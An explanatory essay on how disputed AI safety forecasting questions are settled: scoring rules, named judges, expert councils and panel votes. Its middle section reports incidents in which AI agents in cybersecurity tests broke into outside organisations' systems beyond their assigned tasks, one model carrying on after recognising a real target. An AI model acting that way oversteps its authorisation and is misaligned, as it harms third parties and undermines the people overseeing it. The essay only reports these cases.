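# How contested outcomes are settled in AI safety forecasts: named judges, agreement panels, objection periods and default answers

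## What is left to judge once a forecast has written criteria?

AI safety forecasting is the practice of putting probabilities on future events that bear on the dangers of artificial intelligence, such as a cyberattack by an AI system or a law restricting the training of large models. Forecasters do this on Metaculus, a website that awards points for accuracy, on Manifold, a market that runs largely on play money, and on exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where traders stake real money. On all of these platforms, someone has to declare afterwards what happened. This is nearly trivial for an election but harder for AI safety, because the events are often unprecedented and companies hold much of the evidence. Professional question writers work hard to close gaps in the criteria beforehand, but some of their questions are still disputed or cancelled.

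### From wording to score

Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) shows the standard parts of a forecasting question. It opened on 9 December 2024 and closed a day later, so forecasters had one day to enter a probability that such a report would appear before 2025. Each such question has a title, which gives the wording, and resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine which events count as which outcome. It ends with a resolution, the official decision on how the question came out. Here 29 forecasters gave a combined forecast of 5%, and the question resolved "No".

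Then comes the score. The simplest formula is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. The 5% forecast earns (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025. Had the answer been yes, it would have earned (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, a penalty 361 times as large. (Metaculus uses formulas of its own, but the point carries over.)

Squared error also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes the chance of a yes is q and reports p, her expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her report doesn't affect q(1 − q), so she minimizes the penalty only by reporting p = q. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Researchers also use scores to find out which habits make for good forecasts. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good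 Judgment Project*, drew such lessons from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran in the 2010s.

All of this assumes that the outcome is a 1 or a 0. In a contested case, where careful readers disagree about whether an event meets the criteria, the forecaster who said 5% scores 0.0025 if someone rules no and 0.9025 if they rule yes. The scoring rule is still proper, but her best report is now the probability that whoever resolves the question will say yes. That may differ greatly from her probability that the event she cares about will happen.

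### Four kinds of question that are hard to resolve

Better criteria can help, but they may not remove the need for judgment. The founders of the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of AI researchers who volunteered in 2019 to rule on hard questions, identified four kinds of AI question that they found difficult.

Counterfactual questions come up when a system could do something but nobody tries it. In the founders' example, a forecaster in 2000 wants a marker of impressive AI progress, and predicts that by 2020 it will be possible for a program to play the board game Othello at a superhuman level after learning only from games against itself. She seems to have been right in substance, because AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go this way, could very plausibly have done the same with Othello. But by the founders' account nobody had built a powerful Othello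 player like that, so her forecast was strictly wrong. A calibrated forecaster would have anticipated this and spent her effort guessing which projects would attract researchers, when the more interesting question was what the technology could do. The founders' solution was to ask whether the experiment would seem more than 95% certain to work if someone ran it with the technology of 2020 and stated resources. Experts have to judge the answer, because nobody can look it up.

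Researchers also abandon benchmarks, the standard tests on which they compare AI systems. Once the field moves to another test, the answer to a question about scores on the old one depends on academic fashion. The founders mention Dota 2, a video game that a system called OpenAI Five had learnt to play. If later systems train on a new version of the game, somebody has to decide whether the results are comparable, which the founders called a similarity question.

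The founders thought questions about the definitions of terms were more straightforward than the other kinds. Examples include what counts as "hard-coded domain knowledge" and how far a programmer can shape an agent's rewards before the agent no longer learns from "first principles". A shared dictionary of AI terms would help with these questions.

Valuation questions have no natural event to settle them. For example, the founders wanted to know how plausible iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a proposal for training capable AI systems under human oversight, would look in three years. The question could include a long specification of experiments and outcomes, or it could simply ask how plausible IDA will seem to a particular evaluator at that time. The founders added the condition that the evaluator's opinions should be harder to predict than the underlying matter, since otherwise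 forecasters will study the evaluator and neglect the research.

A clearly defined question can still need a judge. *Long list of AI questions* includes one about average yearly worldwide spending on AI training between 2024 and 2040, as a multiple of spending in 2023. A resolution council settles it with a "best estimate", presumably because nobody publishes the spending figures.

### The letter of a question and its purpose

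Clear criteria can still give the wrong answer. Traders on Tradesports, an early online prediction exchange, once bet on whether North Korea would launch a test missile that left its airspace by a set date. North Korea did so, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to comment on what it regarded as an intelligence matter. Tradesports therefore resolved the contract as "no". This was correct under the contract's wording, and the exchange reminded traders that they were obliged to know the rules. But the price was a forecast of a confirmed launch, so it could not be read simply as the chance of a launch.

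A question's written criteria can differ from what the person who asked it wanted to find out, and tightening the criteria can widen that gap. "Will the Senate pass bill H.R. 2280?" is easy to resolve, but the answer is "no" if Congress folds the whole bill into another one. "Will Congress enact a bill such as H.R. 2280?" is closer to what most people want to know, but someone has to interpret "such as". *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a paper on forecasting tournaments about threats to humanity's survival, lists this trade-off between rigour and relevance first among its ten challenges.

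Some forecasters propose that judges follow the intent behind the criteria only where the wording is ambiguous. The rule is sensible but incomplete, because readers disagree about which wordings are ambiguous.

### An invented question and two real events

An invented forecasting question might read, "Before 1 January 2028, will an AI agent acting without authorisation cause serious harm to an outside organisation?" It has an exact deadline and no technical terms, and most readers would say they understand it. Real questions are similar. By November 2025, 16 forecasters had answered Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), and their median date was 20 November 2028.

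Two candidates emerged in July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running internal tests of its models' hacking skills when AI agents in the tests reached the internet, against the company's intentions, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to outside organisations' real systems, affecting three organisations in total. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding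 with an outside testing partner, the connection was live.

Careful people could disagree about whether either event made the answer to the invented question "yes". Both events plainly involved an AI agent and an outside organisation, but each of the other words in the question has at least two defensible readings.

| Wording | Possible reading | Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
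| "without authorisation" | The owner of the systems gave no permission | Yes | Yes |
| "without authorisation" | The agent went beyond its operator's instructions | Yes | Doubtful |
| "serious harm" | Intrusion into working systems is enough | Yes | Yes |
| "serious harm" | Lasting damage or heavy loss | Not on the published evidence | Not on the published evidence |
| "cause" | The agent's actions brought the harm about | Yes | Yes |
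| "cause" | The agent, more than any human mistake, was responsible | Doubtful | No, on Anthropic's account |

"Authorisation" is the easiest term to judge in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes dangerous actions "that no human directed", and METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI had intended, rather than the model having malicious goals of its own. One agent hesitated over an unauthorised step, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it took for authorisation. A judge would presumably disregard that message, but few question writers would have thought to exclude it in advance.

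Anthropic's case is much harder. The models had orders to break into something, and Anthropic says that its prompt set no limits on where they could look, so one could say that they were following orders under a false belief about where they were. But the models behaved differently from one another. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on, in two of them because it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't. If "without authorisation" means that the agent knew it had no permission, somebody has to read the transcripts and decide what each model believed. Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* reproduces the background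 text to a Metaculus question, which explains "independently" as "without human guidance". That doesn't help much here, since humans had guided the models towards a break-in, though not towards these victims.

The victim's own account gives evidence both for and against calling the harm "serious". Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, but it had to rebuild compromised machines and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI later added that agents had copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. In Anthropic's worst incident, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. The two victims Anthropic had reached before publishing had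 noticed nothing. People in computer security often consider a harm serious even if the injured party doesn't know about it, but a newspaper reader might well disagree.

In Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023), forecasters predicted the date of the first report that a chatbot-based agent had done "significant real-world harm". Their median forecast was May 2024. In November 2025 Metaculus still listed the question as waiting for resolution, which could mean that nothing had qualified or that nobody had decided whether anything did.

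The companies' accounts of their own mistakes show that "cause" is open to interpretation. OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring of the models' reasoning for these tests, and it estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. One of its internal teams had seen an agent with forbidden internet access as early as late May. Anthropic calls its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). In one of them, the victim was a company that the model had not targeted and did not know existed. In the everyday sense, the agents caused all of these incidents. But someone who asked the invented question to learn whether AI systems had begun to do damage of their own accord would want to discount the cases that a person's mistake had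 made possible.

### Would longer criteria have settled it?

A forecast's writer can remove some of the judgment about what counts as "serious" by replacing the word with a number. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* sets a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and on the published evidence neither event of July 2026 comes close to it. Someone must still judge what counts as "precipitated" and "malfunction", though. An agent that attacks the wrong company while pursuing its assigned goal may not be malfunctioning.

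To settle "cause", question writers often tie the outcome to what other people say. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), a Metaculus question, required that the disaster "be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack" before 2025. That wording leaves open how many newspapers count as "widely" and what happens if governments and security firms disagree. Nobody had to decide, because the question resolved "No" after a community forecast of 1%. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm* is about whether the agents of July 2026 also took the files that make up any OpenAI model. It depends in the same way on "confirmed", and OpenAI is the party best placed to confirm it.

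A more thorough attempt is Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data*, which a user called cc6 posted under the label of the MIT AI Risk Initiative. It has four conditions and a list of exclusions. The AI must be "deployed" and must act "on its own initiative", no human may have told it to break into those systems, and a government body or international organisation must have described the event as a serious security breach, or news coverage must cite one that did. These criteria settle some points, such as that a company's own blog post can't be enough. But they leave unclear whether the Hugging Face agents, which were running in an internal test, were "deployed". The exclusion for tests covers only fake or fully simulated systems, and Hugging Face is neither. A reader can argue it both ways, and cc6 evidently expected such disputes, because borderline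 cases go to "a good-faith judgment by the creator/mods".

### Three separate choices

That clause is a choice about who decides the outcome. The decider could be the question's author, a named judge (a person, desk or council identified in advance as having the last word) or a panel whose level of agreement is itself the outcome. cc6 also chose a default outcome, with the market resolving "NO" on 1 January 2046 if nobody has documented a qualifying case. Alternatives include a default of "yes" and annulment, which cancels the question so that no forecast on it is scored. The criteria set no rules on who may object to a ruling or for how long, which is also a design choice.

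Applying the three to the invented question shows the differences between them, which are easy to miss. Suppose a judge reads everything Anthropic published and can't decide about "authorisation". If the default is "no", the forecaster who said 5% scores 0.0025. If it is "yes", she scores 0.9025 on the same evidence and with the same judge. An objection period could bring in new evidence. A judge who ruled on the Hugging Face break-in in late July would have done so a month before OpenAI and METR published their reports. If the period was still open, an objector could have brought those reports to the judge, who would still have had to decide what "serious" means.

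## What happens when a named person or council decides?

When a question has a named judge, the judge's ruling determines every forecaster's score, even for those who think the ruling is wrong. Forecasting platforms and bettors have chosen as judges their own staff, expert councils, a single philosopher and sometimes the person who made the forecast.

### Staff for most questions, councils for a few

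On Metaculus, only the site's administrators resolve ordinary public questions. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, as of November 2024, question writers may not give that authority to themselves or other community members, and they should leave little room for discretion in how a question resolves. Metaculus rejects any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it judges the question important enough.

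Fifteen minutes is enough to look up a published statistic, but not to read the reports on the Hugging Face break-in and decide whether the harm was "serious". So the rule disfavors many of the questions that people in AI safety most want to ask, and those questions depend on the exception for importance.

Metaculus administrators often cancel a question when its wording proves ambiguous. Metaculus explains this as a matter of fairness, because if two forecasters read the criteria carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, any ruling will give one of them a poor score through no fault of her own. FutureSearch, which builds AI systems that write and resolve forecasting questions, estimates that roughly 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled. The rate for AI questions is less clear. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, commissioned a set of forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus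 in 2019, and by June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had an unambiguous resolution. Some of the other 42 may not have come due, since the longest ran for more than six years.

Metaculus uses Resolution Councils to make ambiguous resolutions less likely. It reserves them for questions that it thinks could be in the top 1% on the platform by impact. A council can be one person or several, and the resolution criteria name its members. They choose the resolution that best fits the question and its criteria, and their ruling is authoritative. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus may choose a suitable replacement.

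Naming the council in the criteria from the start partly addresses the fairness concern, because both forecasters then know that they are predicting how particular people will read the words. Neither can fairly complain afterwards that she read the words differently, although both can complain if the council does something nobody could have foreseen.

A council also lets Metaculus accept questions it would otherwise turn away. Its guidelines include a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock: could a clairvoyant tell you definitively whether the criteria had come true? Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that struggles with this test, since nobody has defined how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. But if the question ends with "in the opinion of the following three people", it passes, because the clairvoyant only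 has to look up their ruling. This works for almost any question, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of it. Forecasters are then predicting what three people will conclude, which may or may not tell you much about the goals of AI systems.

Judges can also reject outcomes that satisfy the wording by accident. Suppose a question asks whether a government will nationalise an AI lab, and the US government takes over General Motors to rescue the car industry. General Motors has worked on self-driving cars, so a literal reader could answer "yes". But if the question was meant to track state control of advanced AI, the answer should be "no". A council with authority over the question can rule that way, provided the forecasters knew it would consider the question's purpose as well as its wording.

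### The council of 2019

Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, who ran a small forecasting organisation called Parallel, designed the AI Forecasting Resolution Council as a standing body that any forecasting project could use. They had a grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on threats to humanity. They wanted at least five members at first and possibly twenty or more later. Members needed technical training in AI, at PhD-student level or above, and had to come from a range of organisations and research fields. They also had to understand forecasting, including how a question's literal wording can differ from its intent.

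The council would work through questions in batches, about once a quarter. For each batch, the founders expected a member to spend one hour on a first look at the questions, two hours settling the resolutions and two to six hours on overheads, for a symbolic fee. A council of five would therefore need 25 to 45 hours of expert time per batch.

Projects requested a ruling from the AI Forecasting Resolution Council by filling in a form. The council asked for the request worded exactly as its members would see it, and told applicants that their forecasters should know the same wording. Parallel might prepare a briefing to go with it, but the fixed text defined the task. This precaution is sensible because if the judges answer a slightly different question from the one the forecasters answered, the forecasters are scored on something they never predicted.

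Members would publicly pledge to answer as well as they could on a date set in advance. They would then meet and decide by majority vote, without having to give reasons. The founders planned to add each verdict to a public dictionary of AI terms, where it would serve as a precedent.

The founders described majority voting as the only fair method when the answer has to be yes or no. They may have been thinking of a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. It shows that when there are two options, majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single voter's change of mind break a tie. The theorem is about the fairness of the procedure, so it doesn't guarantee that the majority's answer is correct.

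One of the founders' own questions shows how a council fits into the resolution criteria. It asked whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. There were three routes to a "yes":

- a credible report of such a score on a set of problems that DeepMind had published in 2019;
- a judgment by a council of experts that a competent lab would be 95% likely to succeed if it tried;
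- a result on another benchmark that a council judged, with 95% confidence, to be equally impressive.

Thanks to the second and third routes, the question still has an answer if researchers lose interest in DeepMind's problems.

Majority voting can give odd results here, though. Suppose three members think a lab would be 96% likely to succeed and two put the chance at 50%. The vote is three to two for "yes", although the average estimate is only about 78%. If all five say 94%, they vote unanimously for "no", even though their average is higher. Question writers would do better to specify whether each member votes on whether the threshold is met or the members average their estimates first.

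Precedents without reasons are also a weak guide. If the council had ruled that results on a new version of Dota 2 were comparable with results on the old one, and had recorded only a "yes" in a dictionary, forecasters with a similar question about another game wouldn't know whether the members had looked at the rules, the strength of the opponents or the computing power involved.

If the council ever issued a verdict, it didn't become well known. The founders launched the council as a trial, with a first round meant to last about a year, and set up a public database for its rulings. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), another published version of the long list of AI questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned, relies on a "resolution council" for questions that would otherwise have no source to resolve them, and outlines such a council in a separate document. It treats the council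 as something a funder would still have to find or create, which suggests that the 2019 council was no longer available.

Some questions on the list would be hard for a council to settle. One is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. The writers expected that China would probably not publish the figure, so they left the council to make its best good-faith estimate. They were more doubtful about a question on how much risk of human extinction, or of a permanent takeover by AI, would come from the first training run of a given size. They noted that a council could rule on it but wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. This seems right, and it limits the whole approach. A judge is useful when new evidence will emerge that somebody has to interpret, but without such evidence the ruling is just another forecast that is treated as the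 answer.

### Asking Nick Bostrom

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, and 89 were experts. One question relied on a single judge. It asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote the book *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a certain year that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI means, roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

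| Bostrom affirms AGI by | Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | All experts (12 to 15 people) | Experts on AI (5 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85.0% | 87.0% |

The numbers are useful mainly as evidence about the method. They are a poor guide to what forecasters believe now, because few people answered and those who did stopped updating their forecasts a month before the release of ChatGPT.

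The tournament also asked about advanced AI using a more conventional checklist. A single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The experts' median date for this was 2046, which is consistent with their 45.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. In this case, using one philosopher's judgment instead of a detailed checklist doesn't seem to have changed the forecasts much.

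A survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms society to a comparable degree. Superforecasters gave this a median chance of 13% by 2070, whereas in the tournament they had given Bostrom's affirmation 20.5% by 2050. Experts gave 25% by 2070 in the survey and 45.5% by 2050 in the tournament. The comparison is rough, because the survey had more respondents and gave them no incentive to be accurate. Still, the simplest explanation is that participants expected Bostrom to say "yes" to something well short of the survey's definition. Quoting the tournament's figure as "the probability of AGI by 2050" leaves out that the question was about Bostrom's judgment.

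Bostrom was born in 1973 and would turn 127 in 2100. Yet the superforecasters' median rises by 54 percentage points between 2050, when he would be in his late seventies, and 2100. They can hardly have been forecasting a statement from Bostrom himself. Presumably they were forecasting AGI and took his name to mean something like "in the view of a careful person who has thought about this for a long time". The organisers may well have wanted that, but forecasters had to guess how literally to take the judge, and naming a judge should remove that sort of ambiguity.

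When the deadline is nearer, forecasters have good reason to predict how the judge will rule. In the invented question about an AI agent causing "serious harm" without authorisation, suppose a forecaster sees a 2% chance of an event so clear that any judge would rule "yes", a 10% chance of a contested case and an 88% chance of neither. If the judge is strict and would rule "yes" in one contested case out of five, her best forecast is 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 4%. If the judge is lenient and would rule "yes" in four out of five, it is 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 10%. The two forecasts differ only because of the judge, so an hour reading the judge's old blog posts might improve her score more than an hour reading about AI agents.

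The founders of the 2019 council saw this danger, which is probably the most serious objection to single judges. It matters less when contested cases make up a small part of the forecast probability. In the example they make up at least half, and their share is often similarly large in AI safety questions.

### Are five judges better than one?

A larger council should make fewer mistakes, and under ideal conditions the improvement is large. Suppose each of five judges is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048, since there are ten ways to pick the three. The chance is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096 for exactly four and 0.8⁵ = 0.3277 for all five. Adding these gives the council a 94% chance of being right. With 21 members, the chance would be 99.9%. The Marquis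 de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the general result in 1785.

A council's advantage over a single judge depends on its members judging independently, which they may not do. Suppose that in half of all cases the five judges share one opinion, because they learnt the subject the same way or work for the same company, and that this opinion is right 80% of the time. In the other half they judge independently, and their majority is right 94.2% of the time. The council is then right 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.942 = 87% of the time, so it loses half of its advantage over a single judge.

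A council can even do worse than a single judge, because shared training may make its members reliable on familiar cases but mislead all of them on strange ones. Suppose three quarters of cases are familiar and each judge gets 95% of them right, but only 35% of the rest. Each judge is then right 80% of the time overall. A majority of five gets 99.9% of the familiar cases right but only 24% of the strange ones, for a total of 81%, just one percentage point better than a single judge. A council of 21 gets only 77% right, worse than a single judge, because adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the strange cases.

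These numbers are made up, but contested cases are unusual almost by definition. Five computer security researchers would probably agree that the Hugging Face intrusion was "serious", since their profession tends to regard any break-in to a working system that way. Five newspaper editors might agree that it wasn't. Adding a sixth member from the same profession would not change either council's decision. The 2019 founders required a range of employers and research fields, which helps, but they also required everyone to have technical training in AI. That requirement is right for deciding whether two benchmarks are comparable, but a council deciding what counts as harm should include people without that training.

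The tournament offers some evidence on pooling, although it concerns forecasts and not rulings. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants, but no more accurate than extending past trends. Pooling cancels errors that people make independently, but it can do little about assumptions they share. The same worry applies to panels of AI models, such as those Kota (2026) examines in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*.

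The arithmetic also assumes that there is a right answer for the judges to find. In a dispute about what "serious" means, "right" can only mean something like the ruling that the question's author would accept after seeing all the evidence. A council that splits three to two on such a case may have understood it perfectly well. (Some question writers keep that information by making the share of a panel that agrees the outcome itself.)

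### Judges with something at stake

Forecasters often grade their own predictions. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress towards superhuman AI. In February 2026, members of the team graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated that the measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and found that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. They updated the grading that July.

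The predictions that left the graders less discretion produced the less flattering result. The qualitative predictions may really have been better, or the graders may have read their own vague sentences generously because they remembered what they had meant. That memory has some value, since the writers of a prediction know its purpose best, but an outsider can't check it. To their credit, the graders published a number showing the world moving more slowly than their scenario.

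Judges with an interest in the result can partly address the problem by working with outsiders. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey run by the AI Digest. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, produced the analysis jointly with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The survey was meant to follow something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, so the AI Futures Project still had an interest in the result. But it was assessing other people's forecasts, and two other organisations shared responsibility for the analysis.

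A bet by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows how a judge with a stake in the outcome can go wrong even when the terms are good. In June 2022, he bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon be able to put the right objects in the right places. They agreed on five prompts, such as a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat. The best model available in June 2025 would get ten attempts at each, and Alexander would win if it produced an image correct in every detail for at least three prompts. If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern Branwen would decide, or a named substitute if he declined.

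Three months later, Alexander declared victory, citing pictures from Google's Imagen model. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so the pictures showed robots instead. Readers disputed whether the images met the terms, and he withdrew the claim. In July 2025, he announced that he had won, based on images from a newer ChatGPT model that matched the prompts much more closely.

Alexander had good reason to be careful, since thousands of people would see his ruling, but he still called the result too early. The named judge could not prevent this because, under the terms, he became involved only after a disagreement, and Alexander announced the result before there was one. The error was corrected because Alexander had published the pictures, so anyone could compare them with the prompts. That remedy is often missing in AI safety, where a company may hold the evidence and also employ the people best qualified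 to interpret it.

### Reasons, recusal and successors

Publishing reasons would answer several of these complaints. Reasons let readers see whether a judge applied the criteria or went with an impression, and they make precedents usable. A forecaster who reads why an intrusion counted as "serious" learns the standard and can go back to thinking about AI. Without an explanation, she can study only the judge's temperament, so publishing reasons shouldn't encourage forecasters to study the judge, even if it makes the judge easier to predict. The main drawback is that writing reasons takes time, which is presumably why the 2019 founders, who were asking busy researchers to serve for a symbolic fee, didn't require them.

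Recusal, where a judge with a conflict of interest steps aside, makes a council less accurate. If one member of a five-person council withdraws and the other four break ties by tossing a coin, the council's chance of being right falls from 94% to just under 90%, the same as for a council of three. That is a small loss in exchange for removing a biased vote. The loss grows quickly if the question is about a leading AI company and several members must withdraw because they have worked there or own shares in it.

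The 2019 founders put no limit on the number of judges, because they could always pick at random who would vote on each verdict. Random selection would help here too, although they proposed it for a different reason. With a large enough pool, a conflicted judge is easy to replace. Forecasters who don't know which judges will vote also can't prepare for one person's quirks, so they have to predict how the pool as a whole would read the wording. But two similar cases may go to judges with different views, which is hard on anyone who relied on the first ruling.

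Long deadlines are harder to deal with. Metaculus can appoint a replacement judge so that a question can still be resolved, but the forecaster then has to predict whom Metaculus will choose as well as what that person will decide. For a question about 2100, she also has to assume that Metaculus will still exist. The 2019 council planned a first round of about a year, while some of the questions people wanted to ask about AI ran for decades. Criteria can name successors, as Alexander's bet did, but a list of living people only postpones the problem. Naming an office, such as the presidency of a national academy of sciences, would avoid relying on any one person's lifespan, but nobody today can know how the holder of that office in 2100 will understand the word "serious".

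## What happens when the outcome is a panel's level of agreement?

Some question writers make a vote itself the outcome. They ask what share of a defined group will say that something has happened, or whether that share will pass a threshold. This is called intersubjective resolution. By contrast, a council voting on whether an intrusion was "serious" is trying to establish a fact about the intrusion. Intersubjective resolution makes an outcome easy to establish, because somebody only has to count the answers. But forecasters are then predicting a vote, and even the people who run a survey can mistake that for a prediction about AI.

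The Forecasting Research Institute uses the method in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey that began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, who each earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

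The institute settles LEAP questions with published data or commissioned research where it can, and calls this ground truth. Where there are no data, panellists estimate the true value on the resolution date. But some questions are about the panel itself, such as what percentage of panellists will choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" in December 2030 as the best description of AI progress. Murphy and colleagues classify this as ground truth too, which is understandable because the number of votes will be a matter of fact, although each vote will be an opinion.

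### The AGI question

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a LEAP survey from April and May 2026. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than 50% of LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists. They also gave the year in which they expected this, supposing that it happened at all. AGI here means a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

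- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, with 2025 as the standard for human performance.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it would, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

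The experts' median date of 2050 applies only to the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees before 2100, so it doesn't mean that experts expect AGI by 2050. A forecaster who held all the experts' median views would give 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% for a majority by 2050. Her probability would reach 50% in about 2058, when a straight line between the published dates puts the conditional probability at 62.5%. This date is rough because medians from different people don't strictly combine like this. The 40% is a little below what experts in the 2022 tournament gave for Nick Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050, but the judge, definition and forecasters are all different, so the gap doesn't mean expectations have fallen.

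The definition is much more exact than anything in the Bostrom question, and fixing human performance at its 2025 level is a good idea, because workers who used AI to do their jobs better would otherwise keep raising the bar. But a panellist who took "every" literally would have to vote no if AI systems fell short in a single occupation, such as hostage negotiation. Nobody could test every occupation, so in practice panellists would be voting on their overall impression of the evidence. A footnote in the same publication instead describes the event as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This is stricter in using the best human rather than the 90th percentile, but looser in covering only "the vast majority" of tasks rather than every occupation. Panellists who only dimly remembered the definition could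 easily vote on something like the footnote.

### Who would vote in 2100?

The institute planned LEAP as a three-year project. A panellist who was 30 in 2026 would be 104 in 2100, so hardly any of the present panel could vote at the deadline. More of them could vote at the median date, 2050, when she would be 54. Somebody would still have to keep polling the panel, because the question includes the year in which a majority first agrees.

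If LEAP no longer exists by the December 2030 vote, or its make-up has changed significantly, the institute will recruit a panel of 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% people from industry and 35% policy experts. The published summary of the AGI question leaves open who would vote in 2100, but a similar rule could work. A panel has an advantage over a named judge such as Nick Bostrom because an organiser can replace it by following the same recruitment procedure again.

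The mix of fields on the panel can still decide the outcome. Suppose that one day 70% of computer scientists agree that AGI exists, along with 60% of people in industry, 40% of policy experts and 30% of economists. These percentages are invented, but the three sets of weights below come from Murphy and colleagues.

| Field | Share who agree (invented) | Mix promised for the 2030 vote | Mix of actual respondents | Equal weights, as in published results |
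|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 70% | 40% | 22% | 25% |
| Economics | 30% | 10% | 24% | 25% |
| Industry | 60% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| Policy | 40% | 35% | 34% | 25% |
| Whole panel | | 54% agree | 48% agree | 50% agree |

Only the mix promised for 2030 gives a majority. With equal weights, the result is exactly 50%, which does not meet the requirement of "more than 50%". The promised mix probably differs from the actual one because recruitment continued after the institute wrote the question.

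The fields may not disagree this much in practice. The differences between the four groups' forecasts in the first three LEAP surveys were small and rarely statistically significant. But economists and computer scientists who agree about the future may still disagree about whether an existing system counts as AGI.

### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

As with a named judge, a forecaster may give one probability that something will happen and another that a panel will say it has. With a panel, she can also predict what share of the members will say so, and that share may differ from both probabilities.

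Suppose a panellist believes there is a 23% chance that AI progress will be rapid by the end of 2030. If it is, she thinks there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer. If it isn't, she thinks there is still a 20% chance that the panel will choose "rapid", perhaps because experts get carried away by recent products. Her probability that the panel will say "rapid" is then

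0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 36%.

So she should say 36% if the question is about the panel's verdict, although she gives rapid progress itself only a 23% chance. More than two fifths of the 36% comes from cases where the panel is wrong.

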